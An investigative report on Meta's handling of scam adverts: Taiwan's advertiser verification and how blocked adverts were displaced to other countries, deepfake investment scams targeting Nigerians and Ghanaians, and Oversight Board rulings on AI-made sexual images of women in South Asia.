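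A fall of 29% is modest for a rule meant to shut out anonymous advertisers. One reason may be that many scammers don't mind identifying themselves or can pretend to be someone else. Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If that compares total amounts, the advertisers who had submitted their details produced a third of it. Consultants Meta hired to study fraud in China found that advertisers there used AI to fake documents in case the company tried to verify them. Stone, Meta's spokesman, told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other measures, a view the 29% fall supports.

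*Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026), an article from King of Computer Media, reports police figures on all telephone and online fraud. Losses were 71% lower in July 2026 than in August 2024, and people reported 43% fewer cases. The advertising rules can't explain all of this drop, since many of these scams never involved an advert.

Some of the fraud also changed form. Losses to scams that use online posts and one-page shopping sites, which typically offer a single cheap product, rose by 733%. Anyone can publish an ordinary post on Facebook or on Threads, Meta's text-based network, without advertiser verification. Meta said it had suspended more than 7,900 Threads users since June over cheap-goods and free-gift scams. Its platforms still featured in 84% of the fraud cases that the Ministry of the Interior counted in the first four months of 2026.

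| Change in Taiwan | Who measured it | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down by up to 29% | Meta | Scam adverts, after verification (Taiwan and Singapore) | Immediate effect |
| Down 96% | Digital ministry | Scam adverts involving investments | About a year, all measures together |
| Down 94% | Digital ministry | Scam adverts involving impersonation | About a year, all measures together |
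| Down 71% | Police | Reported losses to telephone and online fraud | August 2024 to July 2026 |
| Up 733% | Police | Losses to post and one-page shopping scams | Not stated |

Verification can also give the police a name, a benefit these numbers don't measure. In Tainan, a city in southern Taiwan, an advertising company published large numbers of adverts impersonating investment experts. Meta closed the accounts, preserved the evidence and passed what it knew to the government, and prosecutors broke up the group. This worked because the company was in Taiwan, and a verified name in another country is much less useful to Taiwanese police.

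### How a blocked advert reaches other people

Suppose someone selling a fake trading app runs one campaign in Taiwan, Brazil and the Philippines, with a single budget. Whenever a user opens Facebook, Meta holds an instant auction among the adverts it could show them. Its software bids for the seller and divides the budget among the three countries according to where it predicts the best results for the money.

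Taiwan then requires verification, and the seller ignores the request. Meta takes the advert out of auctions for Taiwanese users. But the campaign keeps its full budget and is still running in Brazil and the Philippines, so the software spends the Taiwanese share of the money there, and people in those countries see the advert more often. This happens without the seller doing anything or anyone at Meta deciding to send the advert to them.

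Meta's experiments found that fraudulent adverts fell in Taiwan after the rule changed, but the company's algorithms showed them to users in other markets instead. A March 2025 document says of the adverts blocked in Taiwan that "revenue was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and adds, "This would go for harm as well." Another analysis concluded that advertisers who had to verify in only one country would shift their harm to others. This shift of harm to places without the rule is called displacement.

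Displacement can even increase the number of people who see a scam, because ad views cost much less in some countries than in others. In an example with invented numbers, Taiwan's rule blocks $10,000 of scam advertising priced at $5 per thousand views, which spares Taiwanese users 2 million views. Meta's software reroutes 80% of the money, or $8,000, to a country where a thousand views cost $1, which buys 8 million views. Scammers spend $2,000 less but get four times as many views in the second country as they lost in Taiwan.

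The general rule for the money is:

*net cut in spending = blocked amount × (1 − rerouted share)*

If verification cut scam spending in Taiwan by 29% and 80% of the blocked spending was rerouted elsewhere, worldwide scam spending would fall by just under 6% of what scammers had been spending in Taiwan.

Total views also depend on prices, and they rise whenever the rerouted share of the money is larger than the new price divided by the old one. In the example that ratio is $1 to $5, so rerouting more than 20% of the money raises the total. If the money had gone to a country where views cost $10 per thousand, the $8,000 would have bought only 800,000 views, and fewer people would have seen the scam overall.

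Views also don't measure harm. People in the second country may have less money for scammers to take, but a smaller loss can hurt them more. In the example, total dollar losses rise if each view there costs people more than a quarter of what a view in Taiwan did.

The leaked documents don't show how close this is to reality. Reuters reports that Meta recouped "much" of the lost revenue, but gives no percentage and doesn't name the countries that received the adverts. The money could have gone to low-coverage markets, the United States, or both. The evidence that displacement happens is strong, since it comes from Meta's own experiments. It is a reasonable guess, based on prices, that the adverts end up mainly in poorly protected countries.

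Automatic rerouting also requires a campaign that targets more than one country. If a scammer targets only Taiwan with a Mandarin advert in which a fake Taiwanese businessman recommends shares, the advert can't be rerouted. To spend the money elsewhere, the scammer has to make a new advert with a different face and language. Generative AI has made such adverts cheap to produce, so this partly manual displacement has probably become easier too.

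Horwitz's test adverts, which promised 10% a week, show how easily an advertiser can get around a national rule. Barred from Taiwan and Singapore, he chose other countries, including India and Brazil, where Meta's tools suggested that responses would be cheaper. Opening each account cost him $30 or less, paid in cryptocurrency, and he planned to spend about $300 on the adverts. In four days they drew well over 100 clicks and more than three dozen enquiries, and Horwitz told everyone who wrote that he was a reporter. One enquiry came from a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work. It shows that adverts barred from Taiwan can also reach people in the United States, the world's richest advertising market.

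### What verification would cost Meta

Meta's staff wrote that unless the company enforced verification everywhere, it would mostly be relocating scams. Briefing notes prepared for Mark Zuckerberg included the same point and a warning that regulators in the countries that received the extra fraud would probably crack down as well. Stone said he couldn't determine whether Zuckerberg received the notes.

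That warning is an argument for countries like Taiwan acting alone. A national law moves some fraud abroad, but it also pushes other governments to pass similar laws, which leaves fewer places for the fraud to go. This works only in countries whose regulators notice the increase and can threaten Meta with serious penalties. Countries with weak enforcement may get more scams without any added protection.

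According to the documents, Meta could introduce verification in less than six weeks in any country where it operates. The company estimated that doing so everywhere would cost about $2 billion, or 1.2% of its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Staff thought it could also lose up to 4.8% of revenue, or almost $8 billion, by blocking unverified advertisers. By comparison, in the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't allowed to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

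A firm that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser, which one document describes as too expensive. Stone said Meta turned the firm down because its process took too long, regardless of the price. Managers also worried that if everyone had to be verified, fewer businesses might pay for Verified for Business, a subscription costing up to $349.99 a month that gives companies a badge and better customer support.

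In November 2024 Meta staff suggested announcing a goal of verifying all advertisers, partly so that the company could set its own timetable and definition of verification. They planned to announce it in the first half of 2025, then postponed the announcement and later cancelled it. The documents don't include a reason. Meta instead took what it called a "reactive only" stance, accepting universal verification only where the law required it. Google had announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them.

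A "general global playbook" gave Meta's staff steps for slowing a country's move towards mandatory advertiser verification. Under it, Meta would offer a voluntary scheme a year before the expected rule and ask for time to see how it worked. Six months later, it would require verification from "new and risky" advertisers. If the government insisted on verifying all advertisers, staff would keep asking for an extension. Stone disputed that Meta has tried to stall or weaken regulation. He said its work with regulators is part of a wider effort against scams, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

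Meta learned one of these tactics in Japan, where it searched its Ad Library for the same terms as regulators and deleted what came up. It did this because it expected Japan to require verification. Staff recorded finding fewer than 100 scam adverts in the last week of the operation and none in its final four days. Fumiaki Kobayashi, a ruling-party legislator, told the local press that fraudulent adverts were already decreasing. Japan didn't introduce the requirement.

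In Hong Kong, Meta helped financial regulators write a voluntary "anti-scam charter", which Google also signed. In July 2025 a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that the regulators had relaxed rules that would have required financial advertisers to be verified, and that the final wording contained no new commitments. The regulators told Reuters that verification is one of many ways to protect investors and that they have no power to require it. Google said it had joined on its own initiative.

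These two cases make Taiwan look less typical. All three governments were worried about scam adverts, but only Taiwan's set penalties high enough to threaten Meta's profits. However, the lobbyist and the staff who wrote up the Japanese operation had an interest in claiming success, and either of the other two governments might have held back for its own reasons.

### Fraud that starts in China

A rule about who may advertise to Taiwanese users protects only those users, whereas action against the advertisers protects people in every country where their adverts would have run. Meta tried taking such action against advertisers in China in 2024.

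China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them abroad. Those companies spent $18.4 billion doing so in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of its China revenue came from adverts for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta set up a team that had cut the share to 9% by the end of the year. According to a document from late 2024, Meta asked the team to pause its work after a change of strategy and a "follow-up from Zuck". Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the team was always meant to be temporary, that Zuckerberg didn't order it to disband, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. He also said Meta had blocked or removed 46 million adverts from its Chinese partners over 18 months, usually before anyone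 saw them.

The Chinese case also shows why it matters whom a company verifies. Meta sells most of its adverts in China through 11 large agencies. They let smaller agencies use their accounts, and the smaller agencies bring in the actual advertisers, so Meta often doesn't know who is behind an advert. In 2024 Meta resumed verifying new agencies after a pause. It found that half of the advertising from the newly verified ones, which was worth $240 million a year, broke its safety rules. It stopped verifying new agencies again late that year.

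More than half of the adverts from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 biggest advertisers, broke Meta's rules on deceptive practices. When Reuters went to the company's listed location, it found a residential street in a mountain town where the address didn't exist. Meta said it had since cut ties with the company.

Scam ads move between accounts as well as between countries. In May 2025 Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking adverts in a month. Most of the accounts were protected by the agencies' special status. When asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, one employee answered that "the revenue impact is too high". Staff proposed closing only the worst accounts, which brought in $2.8 million a month, and expected the advertisers to return through other accounts. Stone said that those figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many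 dozens of accounts.

### Thailand, Poland and the 2026 pledge

Since then Meta has introduced verification in more places, but often only for some advertisers. *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand* (Hyde-Carter, 2025), a Meta announcement from October 2025, gave advertisers who met the company's "risk criteria" up to seven days to verify who paid for their adverts and who benefited from them. Those who failed would be unable to reach users in Thailand, but the announcement mentions no consequences for their adverts elsewhere. The same design sent Taiwan's blocked adverts abroad. Requiring verification only from risky advertisers also resembles the middle step of the playbook, and Reuters lists Thailand among the countries where Meta used it. Hyde-Carter describes the change as a way to keep the platform safe and comply with local guidelines.

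In August 2026, Meta announced compulsory verification for anyone advertising financial services to Polish users. iMagazine's *Wniosek o miliardową karę i nagły zwrot* (2026) reports that the announcement came a few days after the Polish government asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250 million. Rafał Brzoska, head of the parcel company InPost, was also threatening legal action because scammers had been using AI-generated versions of him to sell fake investments. The magazine leaves open whether Meta was responding to this pressure or following its own schedule.

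In the Polish dispute, Meta also said that reports of scam adverts in Poland had fallen by 83% in two years. But when CERT Polska, the national cybersecurity response team, reported obvious scams to Meta as a test, the company refused to remove 86.8% of them. Both figures could be accurate, because people who see most of their reports rejected may well stop sending them. A fall in reports is therefore weak evidence of a fall in scams, and the same caution applies to Stone's worldwide figure of 50%.

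Poland's new rule covers roughly what Taiwan's did in 2023, before Taiwanese regulators decided that verifying only financial advertisers wasn't working. It won't stop ads for fake shops or miracle cures.

In its broadest promise, Meta said in March 2026 that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. In 2024 the figure was 55%, according to the documents. The checks would cover the riskiest categories, and the remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses "like your local ice cream shop".

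In early December 2026 there was still no way to tell whether Meta would keep this promise, which runs to 31 December. The closest thing to a progress report is Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026), a Turkish news article from 19 November in which Sezen Yeşil, Meta's policy director for Turkey and Azerbaijan, says that 50% of the company's advertisers are verified. The pledge, however, concerns a share of revenue. Because a few big companies spend far more than thousands of small shops, the verified half could easily account for 90% of revenue, or for much less.

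Even if Meta reaches 90%, the countries with the least protection may gain little. Africa, Latin America and the Middle East bring in only about 11% of its revenue, so the company could come within a percentage point of its goal without verifying a single advertiser there. It probably won't, given its promise to cover the riskiest categories everywhere, but a target measured in revenue gives Meta the least reason to check advertisers where adverts are cheapest. The unverified 10% would also be worth about $20 billion a year at 2025 levels, more than the $16 billion that Meta once projected it would earn in 2024 from adverts for scams and banned goods, an estimate that Stone called "rough and overly-inclusive".

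## Deepfake investment adverts aimed at Nigerians

A verification target measured in revenue gives Meta little reason to check advertisers in markets like Nigeria. *Meta policies fail*, Suleiman's (2026) investigation for the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times, reported on 8 October that scam adverts and deepfakes of Nigerian public figures had flooded Facebook despite Meta's rules against them. Some of the adverts specifically targeted Nigerians.

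Local journalists have traced several such adverts. *AI Scams Evade Crackdown in Nigeria*, Yusuf's article for the news site Legit.ng, examines one from April 2026 in which Senator Natasha Akpoti-Uduaghan appears to offer viewers up to N14 million a month for an investment of N430,000 (about $310). The maximum monthly return is roughly 33 times the stake. The fake senator says that an AI system does the trading and promises to refund anyone who earns less than N1 million in the first week. More than 1,000 people reacted to the post. Some commenters asked if it was true, and one thanked her for her kindness. The senator's media aide told Yusuf that the clip was entirely fabricated.

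Within an hour, Yusuf saw four more sponsored posts of the same kind. They imitated people including the opposition politician Peter Obi, the billionaire Aliko Dangote and the broadcaster Kadaria Ahmed.

The senator's pitch was in English, for which platforms generally have the most moderators and the best software, so a shortage of Hausa or Yoruba speakers at Meta can't explain why the advert ran.

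### The video and the account

Much of the video in a scam advert can be genuine. allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (2026) describes a 2025 campaign that put a cloned voice over real footage of the influencer Martins Vincent Otse, who seemed to recommend an online chatting scheme paying up to $1,000 a month. For the video of Ahmed, the scammers joined a 2022 Arise News interview to a clip of a presenter from a rival station, Channels Television, who introduced her as speaking "on behalf of the government". Ahmed has never been a public official, and the two stations wouldn't share a broadcast. A Nigerian who follows the news could spot both mistakes, but a reviewer abroad probably couldn't.

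Another fake used the face of Olamide Odekunle, a newsreader at the Nigerian station TVC. *Meta's moderation gap*, a report by the Nigerian investigative newsroom ICIR, notes that TVC had launched AI newsreaders modelled on its staff, including Odekunle, in the same month. Viewers who knew this may have expected her to look slightly artificial.

Scammers also need an account to advertise from, and an old or verified one has a history that may make it look safer to both users and software. A page called Nigeria Daily Report published the senator's video. It was created in 2023 under a different name and renamed on 13 April 2026, two days before Yusuf saw the advert. Its contact details suggest that the people running it may be in Vietnam. In Ghana, scammers advertised through the verified account of Bianca Walkden, a British Olympic taekwondo athlete, which had been inactive since June 2023,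 according to *Meta’s ad failures fuel AI-powered investment scams in Ghana*, an August 2026 investigation by the West African fact-checking organisation DUBAWA.

### Review, price and delivery

The advert then goes to review, where Meta bans an advertiser only if its software estimates at least a 95% chance that the advertiser is a fraudster. If the software gives 1,000 advertisers a 90% chance each, and its estimates are accurate, about 900 of them are running scams, but none reaches the threshold for a ban.

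A threshold like this implies a judgment about which mistake is worse. Let *F* be the harm from leaving one fraudster in place and *H* the harm from banning one honest advertiser. If *p* is the probability of fraud, a ban does more good than harm when

*p × F > (1 − p) × H*, which means *p > H ÷ (H + F)*.

A 95% threshold implies that *H* is 19 times *F*, so the rule makes sense if banning one honest business is as bad as failing to ban 19 fraudsters. This comparison is slightly more favourable to Meta than it sounds, because the company charges likely fraudsters more, and *F* is the harm that remains after that surcharge.

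An example with invented numbers shows how the surcharge, which Meta calls a penalty bid, might work. An honest shop bids $6 for a thousand views, and a suspected scammer bids $10 for the same views. In a simple auction the winner pays just enough to beat the next bid, so the scammer wins and pays about $6. If Meta counts suspects' bids at half their value, the scammer's $10 counts as $5 and the shop wins. But a scammer who bids $14 still wins, and now pays about $12. Meta sells fewer scam adverts and earns more from each one it sells, which is the trade-off described in its documents. Stone said that total advertising revenue fell slightly in testing, so the policy doesn't seem to have been a way to make money.

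Even so, a surcharge may not deter a scammer whose scheme works. Horwitz's test campaign had a budget of about $300 and brought in enquiries for roughly $8 each. A single N430,000 deposit would cover a campaign of that size. If Meta doubled the price, the scammer would need two deposits. Enquiries from Nigerians may cost more or less than $8, but the margin is large.

Meta also acts on repeated violations, but slowly. According to a 2024 document described in the Reuters stories collected by the Pulitzer Prizes, a small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes. Most of the pages that DUBAWA examined had few posts and few followers, and seemed to exist only to run adverts. A scammer who moves to a new page after each removal would rarely reach eight flags.

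Once an advert is running, Meta's software targets the people most likely to respond. According to the company's documents, users who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them, because the system treats the click as a sign of interest. Someone tempted by the fake senator, and so probably more vulnerable to scams, may therefore be shown the fake Obi next.

Personalisation also complicates the evidence. Yusuf thought it explained why four more adverts appeared so quickly. Journalists who open scam adverts for work will see far more of them than their neighbours do, so their impression that Facebook is flooded may be partly an effect of their own clicks. Reach figures would settle this, but Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, points out that Meta shares those for the European Union and Britain. Researchers in Nigeria have to rely on views and reactions. Meta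 reported removing more than 159 million scam adverts in 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026), but that figure is worldwide, so it doesn't help either.

### From the advert to the payment

The senator's video sent viewers to a website and asked them to leave their details. The video of Ahmed sent them to a site where they could supposedly earn $700 a day. That site's address dated from 2006 and had belonged to a web designer in Ayr, Scotland, whose entry in a British business directory still linked to it. Yusuf considered the switch from a personal portfolio to an online brokerage a typical sign of fraud. An old address also gets past any filter that flags new websites. Other scammers use new addresses, and DUBAWA found one registered only four days before its advert began to spread widely.

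DUBAWA followed a Ghanaian scam to its payment page. The scam's adverts copied the branding of two Ghanaian broadcasters, Joy News and TV3, and promoted an investment adviser called Abena Mensah. The link opened a chat with a bot on the messaging app Telegram, which promised guaranteed daily earnings. The bot sent DUBAWA's reporters to a channel with 3,314 subscribers, full of testimonials and screenshots of profits. When they delayed, it messaged them again a few hours later, saying that only their hesitation stood in the way.

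By this stage the victim has left Facebook, so the chat continues even if Meta reviews the advert and removes it.

Finally, the bot asked for a deposit of GH¢450, or about $40. A payment page offered two banks and two mobile money services, which let people send cash by phone. Each of the four accounts was in a different man's name rather than Abena Mensah's, which makes it harder for victims to work out who has their money.

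The operators may not all be in Ghana. The bot's voice notes had an accent that DUBAWA judged not to be Ghanaian, and the audio files had Russian labels. This is weak evidence, since a local criminal could have bought the recordings ready-made. The payment accounts suggest local involvement, because somebody has to be able to collect the money.

Few victims are documented, and neither Yusuf nor the ICIR names anyone who lost money. The best testimony comes from Kayode Okikiolu, a Channels Television presenter whose face has appeared in fake adverts for sex drugs, a hypertension cure, games and Ponzi schemes. Okikiolu told the ICIR that people had tried a game after seeing him promote it, and that those who were cheated almost blamed him. A senior government official rang him to ask for the hypertension drug. In Ghana, the Cyber Security Authority recorded about $883,000 in losses to online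 fraud of all kinds in the first half of 2026. The true figure is probably higher, since many people who lose $40 won't report it.

### What frontline reviewers could remove

Nigerian fact-checkers say that reporting a scam advert often achieves nothing. A deepfake of the banker Tony Elumelu offered N1 million a week on a N400,000 deposit. It stayed live despite hundreds of comments calling it a scam, even after its link stopped working. The fake TVC video went up on 22 May 2025 and was still online in mid-July.

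A fact-checker whom the ICIR calls Olayinka compared nearly identical adverts from two wellness brands, both using AI images of public figures. Meta quickly removed the one that Olayinka says targeted Europe, while the one aimed at Nigerians stayed up for days until its creator took it down. This fits the idea that stricter laws lead to faster removal, but it is one pair of adverts, and other differences between the two accounts could explain the outcome.

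A case from Brazil suggests that more staff would not have been enough. It reached the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions and can overrule them on individual posts. In September 2024 a Facebook user posted a deepfake of the retired footballer Ronaldo Nazário recommending a gambling game called Plinko. The post claimed that players could earn more than teachers or bus drivers, and it linked to a different game. It drew more than 600,000 views and over 50 reports. Meta's systems didn't prioritize the report or the appeal from the user who brought the case, so no human reviewed either.

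The Oversight Board's 2025 decision, *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*, found that even a reviewer who opened the post would not have had the authority to remove it under the relevant rule. Meta bans posts that impersonate a famous person to defraud people, but only specialist teams could enforce that ban. Meta reasoned that someone has to check whether the celebrity really endorsed the product, and that ordinary reviewers in different regions might judge this inconsistently.

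This worry is reasonable in principle, since celebrities do advertise games and a hurried reviewer could delete a genuine endorsement. The Board answered that many fakes are obvious. In the Ronaldo video, for example, the voice didn't match the lips. It recommended that Meta give ordinary reviewers a list of such signs and let them act on it. It also suspected that Meta was letting through a lot of fraud to protect a small number of real endorsements, whose owners usually have other ways to reach the company. The recommendation should help in Nigeria, where Yusuf and the ICIR both noticed poor lip-syncing, but it will help less as the fakes improve.

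The Board also found a gap between Meta's two sets of rules. Meta had disabled the paid version of the video for breaking its advertising standards but left the original post up, because removing an advert didn't trigger a check of the post behind it. It deleted the post only after the Board took an interest.

More than a year later, in September 2026, the Board criticised Meta again, this time over deepfakes used to harass refugees and women, according to MediaPost's *Meta Deepfake Protections Are 'Inadequate,' Oversight Board Says* (2026).

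### Whose faces Meta checks

Meta has said that it uses facial recognition to catch celebrity deepfakes in adverts, by comparing the faces with stored photographs of known people. This should work well on the Nigerian adverts, because the faces often come from real footage and the language makes no difference. But it can only match people whose photographs are in the system.

The Board's decision doesn't list the countries or people that Meta's system covers, and the Nigerian cases don't show whether it covers Nigerian public figures. Obi and Dangote are among the best-known people in the country, and adverts using both their faces reached one journalist within an hour. Either Meta hadn't added them to the system, or the system failed to stop the adverts. The first problem would be easy to fix, since adding a few thousand Nigerian politicians, presenters and business leaders takes far less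 work than building a classifier for a new language.

Fame doesn't guarantee protection, and Nigeria isn't the only country whose leaders appear in scam adverts. While investigating the Ronaldo case, the Board searched Meta's Ad Library and found over 3,900 active adverts for Plinko apps, some with deepfakes of Cristiano Ronaldo. In April 2025 Meta's staff found $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam adverts from an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that the company's policies wouldn't flag it. Stone said Meta removed those adverts for other reasons.

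Meta's motives for acting may still differ by country. In 2022 it told staff to concentrate on scams that impersonated celebrities and big brands, partly because these could upset advertisers and public figures and so cost it revenue. A Nigerian newsreader has much less influence over Meta's revenue. Okikiolu brought in lawyers, and the platforms answered slowly or not at all. Facebook flagged some of the videos after independent fact-checkers debunked them, but dozens more stayed up.

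### Regulators and police

Nigeria's Securities and Exchange Commission warned in September 2025 that scammers were spreading fake endorsements through Facebook adverts, Instagram videos and Telegram groups. It said it had asked social media companies to act, and threatened to punish influencers who promote illegal schemes. In March 2026 its head said that the commission had shut down at least 400 fraudulent schemes in three years, and that a couple of the people involved had been arrested and prosecuted. These measures target people who run or promote the schemes, whereas Taiwan's law alarmed Meta because it also threatened to punish the platform.

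Ridwan Abiola Kolawole, a communication scholar at the University of Ibadan, told Yusuf that when Nigeria's government suspended Twitter, it made the company agree to terms before restoring access. The suspension is a poor model for dealing with fraud, because the dispute was about politics and suspending a platform also silences millions of innocent users. But it suggests that a large African country can get a platform to respond.

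In the same week as the Premium Times investigation, Britain's National Crime Agency brought police and technology companies together in London from 6 to 9 October for an operation against West African scammers. Participants called it the largest joint operation against scams so far and the first to focus on the region (Starks, 2026, *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation*).

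*West African scam compounds raided, more than 100 suspected trafficking victims 'rescued'* (Martin, 2026) reports that police in Ghana and Nigeria arrested or detained 28 people. Ghanaian officers arrested 19 of them in a raid on a compound outside Accra, where they also seized 303 devices. They identified 117 people whom the US Department of Justice described as trafficking victims and who were waiting to return to Nigeria. The department said that technology companies had removed 3.7 million accounts, pages and groups. Meta, whose information started the operation, gave the same number for Facebook and Instagram alone, so either the other companies removed very little or the two counts are inconsistent. Officials had identified more than $11 million that they might be able to freeze, but didn't say how much they had frozen.

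This is real enforcement in countries with limited police resources, and Meta deserves some credit for it, but it mostly addresses a different problem from the adverts. The National Crime Agency's *NCA hosts international law enforcement and tech industry crackdown on fraud* describes its targets as groups operating across Africa that seek victims "in the UK and beyond". In Hutchinson's *Meta assists with scam crackdown in West Africa* (2026), Meta lists romance scams, military impersonation and cryptocurrency fraud. Wired-Gov's *Fraudsters arrested in Nigeria following NCA intelligence sharing* (2026) reports a similar earlier case, in which Nigerian police, with help from Meta and the British agency, arrested seven men for allegedly running an investment scam aimed at people in Britain and the United States.

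The sums involved help explain this focus. Police identified 89 scam victims during the October operation, with estimated losses of $8.3 million, or about $93,000 each. The total is more than nine times the online fraud losses that Ghana's authority recorded nationwide in six months. Martin doesn't give the victims' nationalities, but few Ghanaians or Nigerians have $93,000 to lose.

African victims get some help from the police. INTERPOL's *Major operation in Africa targeting online scams nets 651 arrests* (2026) covers an operation by 16 African countries in which most of the identified victims were African. With the deepfake adverts, the obstacle is often that the person behind the page is in another country. A Nigerian officer who wants to question the owner of a page apparently run from Vietnam faces much the same problem as the Canadian investigator who traced stolen money to Nigerian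 banks. The accounts that receive the money are easier to reach. In the Abena Mensah scam, they were at Ghanaian banks and mobile money companies under four men's names, though such accounts often belong to people who have lent or sold them to the scammers.

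## Sexual deepfakes of women in South Asia

Police can sometimes trace a scammer through the accounts that collect the money. But a man who posts a fake nude of a woman he knows may never ask for money, so she depends more on the platform to take the picture down.

In July 2024 Meta's Oversight Board ruled on two AI-made nude images of famous women, one Indian and one American. Its ruling, *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), gives an unusually full account of what happened to each picture, though Meta has since changed some of the rules it describes.

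### One image deleted, one left up

The Indian image appeared on an Instagram account that described itself as sharing only AI-generated images of Indian women. It showed a nude woman from behind with her face visible. The same post included a similar picture of her in beachwear, which was probably the original. A user reported it as pornography. Nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so an automated system closed it. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too. The user then went to the Board. After the Board took the case, Meta said it had made a mistake and removed the post.

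The American image showed a nude woman being groped, and the caption named the celebrity she resembled. Someone posted it to a Facebook group for AI creations. Meta's software deleted it automatically because Meta's specialists had already decided that an identical picture from another user broke the rules and added it to a bank of known images. The person appealed the deletion, and the system closed that appeal without review too.

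Meta told the Board that it may automatically close a report if nobody reviews it within 48 hours and its software doesn't detect a high likelihood of a violation, unless the report concerns child sexual abuse. The Indian image was probably hard for that software to judge. Meta's nudity policy banned close-ups of bare buttocks, but the image wasn't a close-up by the company's definition. It instead broke a ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop" because it put a real woman's face on a nude body, which a system that looks only for nudity would miss. The American image broke both rules because it also showed groping.

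The two cases show how much the outcome depended on whether a picture was already in Meta's image bank. The women's nationalities were therefore not the only difference between the cases, and two cases can't show how often Meta fails Indian women.

### How an image gets into the bank

When Meta adds a picture to a bank, software converts it into a *hash*, a string of data calculated from the image. The software then looks for the same image elsewhere on Meta's services and can remove it without waiting for a report.

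This kind of matching can catch copies of a known picture but may miss a new fake made from the same photo. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each hash has 256 ones and zeros, and the software treats two pictures as the same if their hashes differ in at most 30 places. A copy saved at lower quality might differ in ten places, so the software catches it. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128. If a harasser uses the same holiday photo to make a second fake with a different body and pose, the number of differences may be closer to 128 than to 30, and the software misses it. The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani group that runs a helpline, raised this problem with the Board. Banks only recognise images that somebody has already found, and AI makes new ones easily.

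Banks are still valuable because people often reshare the same file. The Rati Foundation, an Indian charity that helps victims of online and offline sexual violence, told the Board that it saw many copies of the same video. Matching also works regardless of the caption's language, so a banked image should be as easy to catch in Bengali posts as in English ones.

Getting an image into the bank is the difficult part. Meta said that its internal teams must generally approve each addition, because the software would repeat any mistake across every copy. That caution is reasonable, but Meta had relied on press reports to decide that the American image was spreading and needed to be added. It found no such reports about the Indian image, and added it only after the Board asked why it hadn't.

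Press coverage is a sensible clue when the victim is a film star, but it helps almost no one else. If a student in Bangladesh finds that her former boyfriend has posted a fake nude of her, newspapers are unlikely to cover it, and she would probably be horrified if one did. If nobody banks the picture, she has to search for each copy and report it, and Meta's system can close each report after 48 hours.

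### What Meta changed

In May 2024, before the ruling, Meta clarified that its nudity policy covers all photorealistic images and that reviewers should treat an image as photorealistic if they are unsure. In October 2025, it added AI-generated pictures to its rules on *non-consensual intimate imagery*, real or synthetic sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person shown.

The Board had also asked Meta to treat the use of AI to make or alter a sexual image as a sign that the woman hadn't agreed to it, but Meta declined. By June 2026, Meta had not replaced the words "derogatory" or "photoshop" either, although it said it was still working on the second. The wording matters in practice. The Rati Foundation, whose work includes getting AI-made sexual images removed from Meta's services, had never heard of the "photoshop" rule and had been reporting the images under other rules,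 such as those on nudity and child exploitation.

A newer case shows how the remaining gap affects a woman who isn't famous. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a June 2026 decision, concerns an eight-second Instagram clip of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's software flagged the clip as possibly harmful the next day, and two users reported it, but no human reviewed it. One of those users told the Board that the woman was a friend, that AI had made the clip and that she hadn't consented.

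Meta's experts looked at the clip only after the Board raised it. They restricted it to adults and left it up, partly because they had no indication that it showed a real person. If the woman had reported it herself, they would have removed it. But she had already closed her account, presumably because the same user kept making sexual content from her image. The Board ordered Meta to delete the clip.

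Meta doesn't generally accept reports from friends because it can't check whether they speak for the woman, and there is a real risk that a false report could remove pictures that adults had shared willingly. The Board proposes letting users choose trusted friends or relatives in advance who can report for them. It also considered letting people opt in to a search for their own face, but dropped the idea because facial recognition raises problems of privacy, surveillance and bias. As a result, the Board didn't recommend searching for the face of the student in Bangladesh, as Meta does for celebrities' faces in scam adverts.

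Where a victim lives also affects how she can report a deepfake. Meta has a special form with a category for deepfake intimate images, but at the time of the June decision only residents of Texas and Florida could use it. Meta said it was extending the form to the rest of the United States. People elsewhere had to use the ordinary menu, with broad categories such as nudity and harassment. India did have a stricter deadline on paper. Its 2021 rules gave platforms 24 hours to remove such images after a complaint, half the time that a 2025 American law allows.

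### What reporting costs the victim

Reporting to the police can also be humiliating. Breakthrough Trust, an Indian charity, told the Board that police and court staff often ask women why they put pictures of themselves online, even when the sexual image is fake.

Reporting to the platform can also achieve little. The Rati Foundation described offenders who publish a video jointly from two accounts. When Meta penalises one account, the offender keeps posting from the other. Anyone trying to stop the abuse then has to watch for the next video and see more of the material. Experts told the Board that victims need ways to report many posts at once and have them removed quickly.

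The greatest danger to a woman may come from relatives who see a deepfake of her and believe it. The Digital Rights Foundation said its helpline had received several cases of AI-made sexual images, including some that targeted Pakistani women living in Italy and Britain. Some of these women later died in so-called honour killings, either in those countries or after being forced to travel to Pakistan. Europe's stricter laws and better-staffed platforms did not keep them safe.

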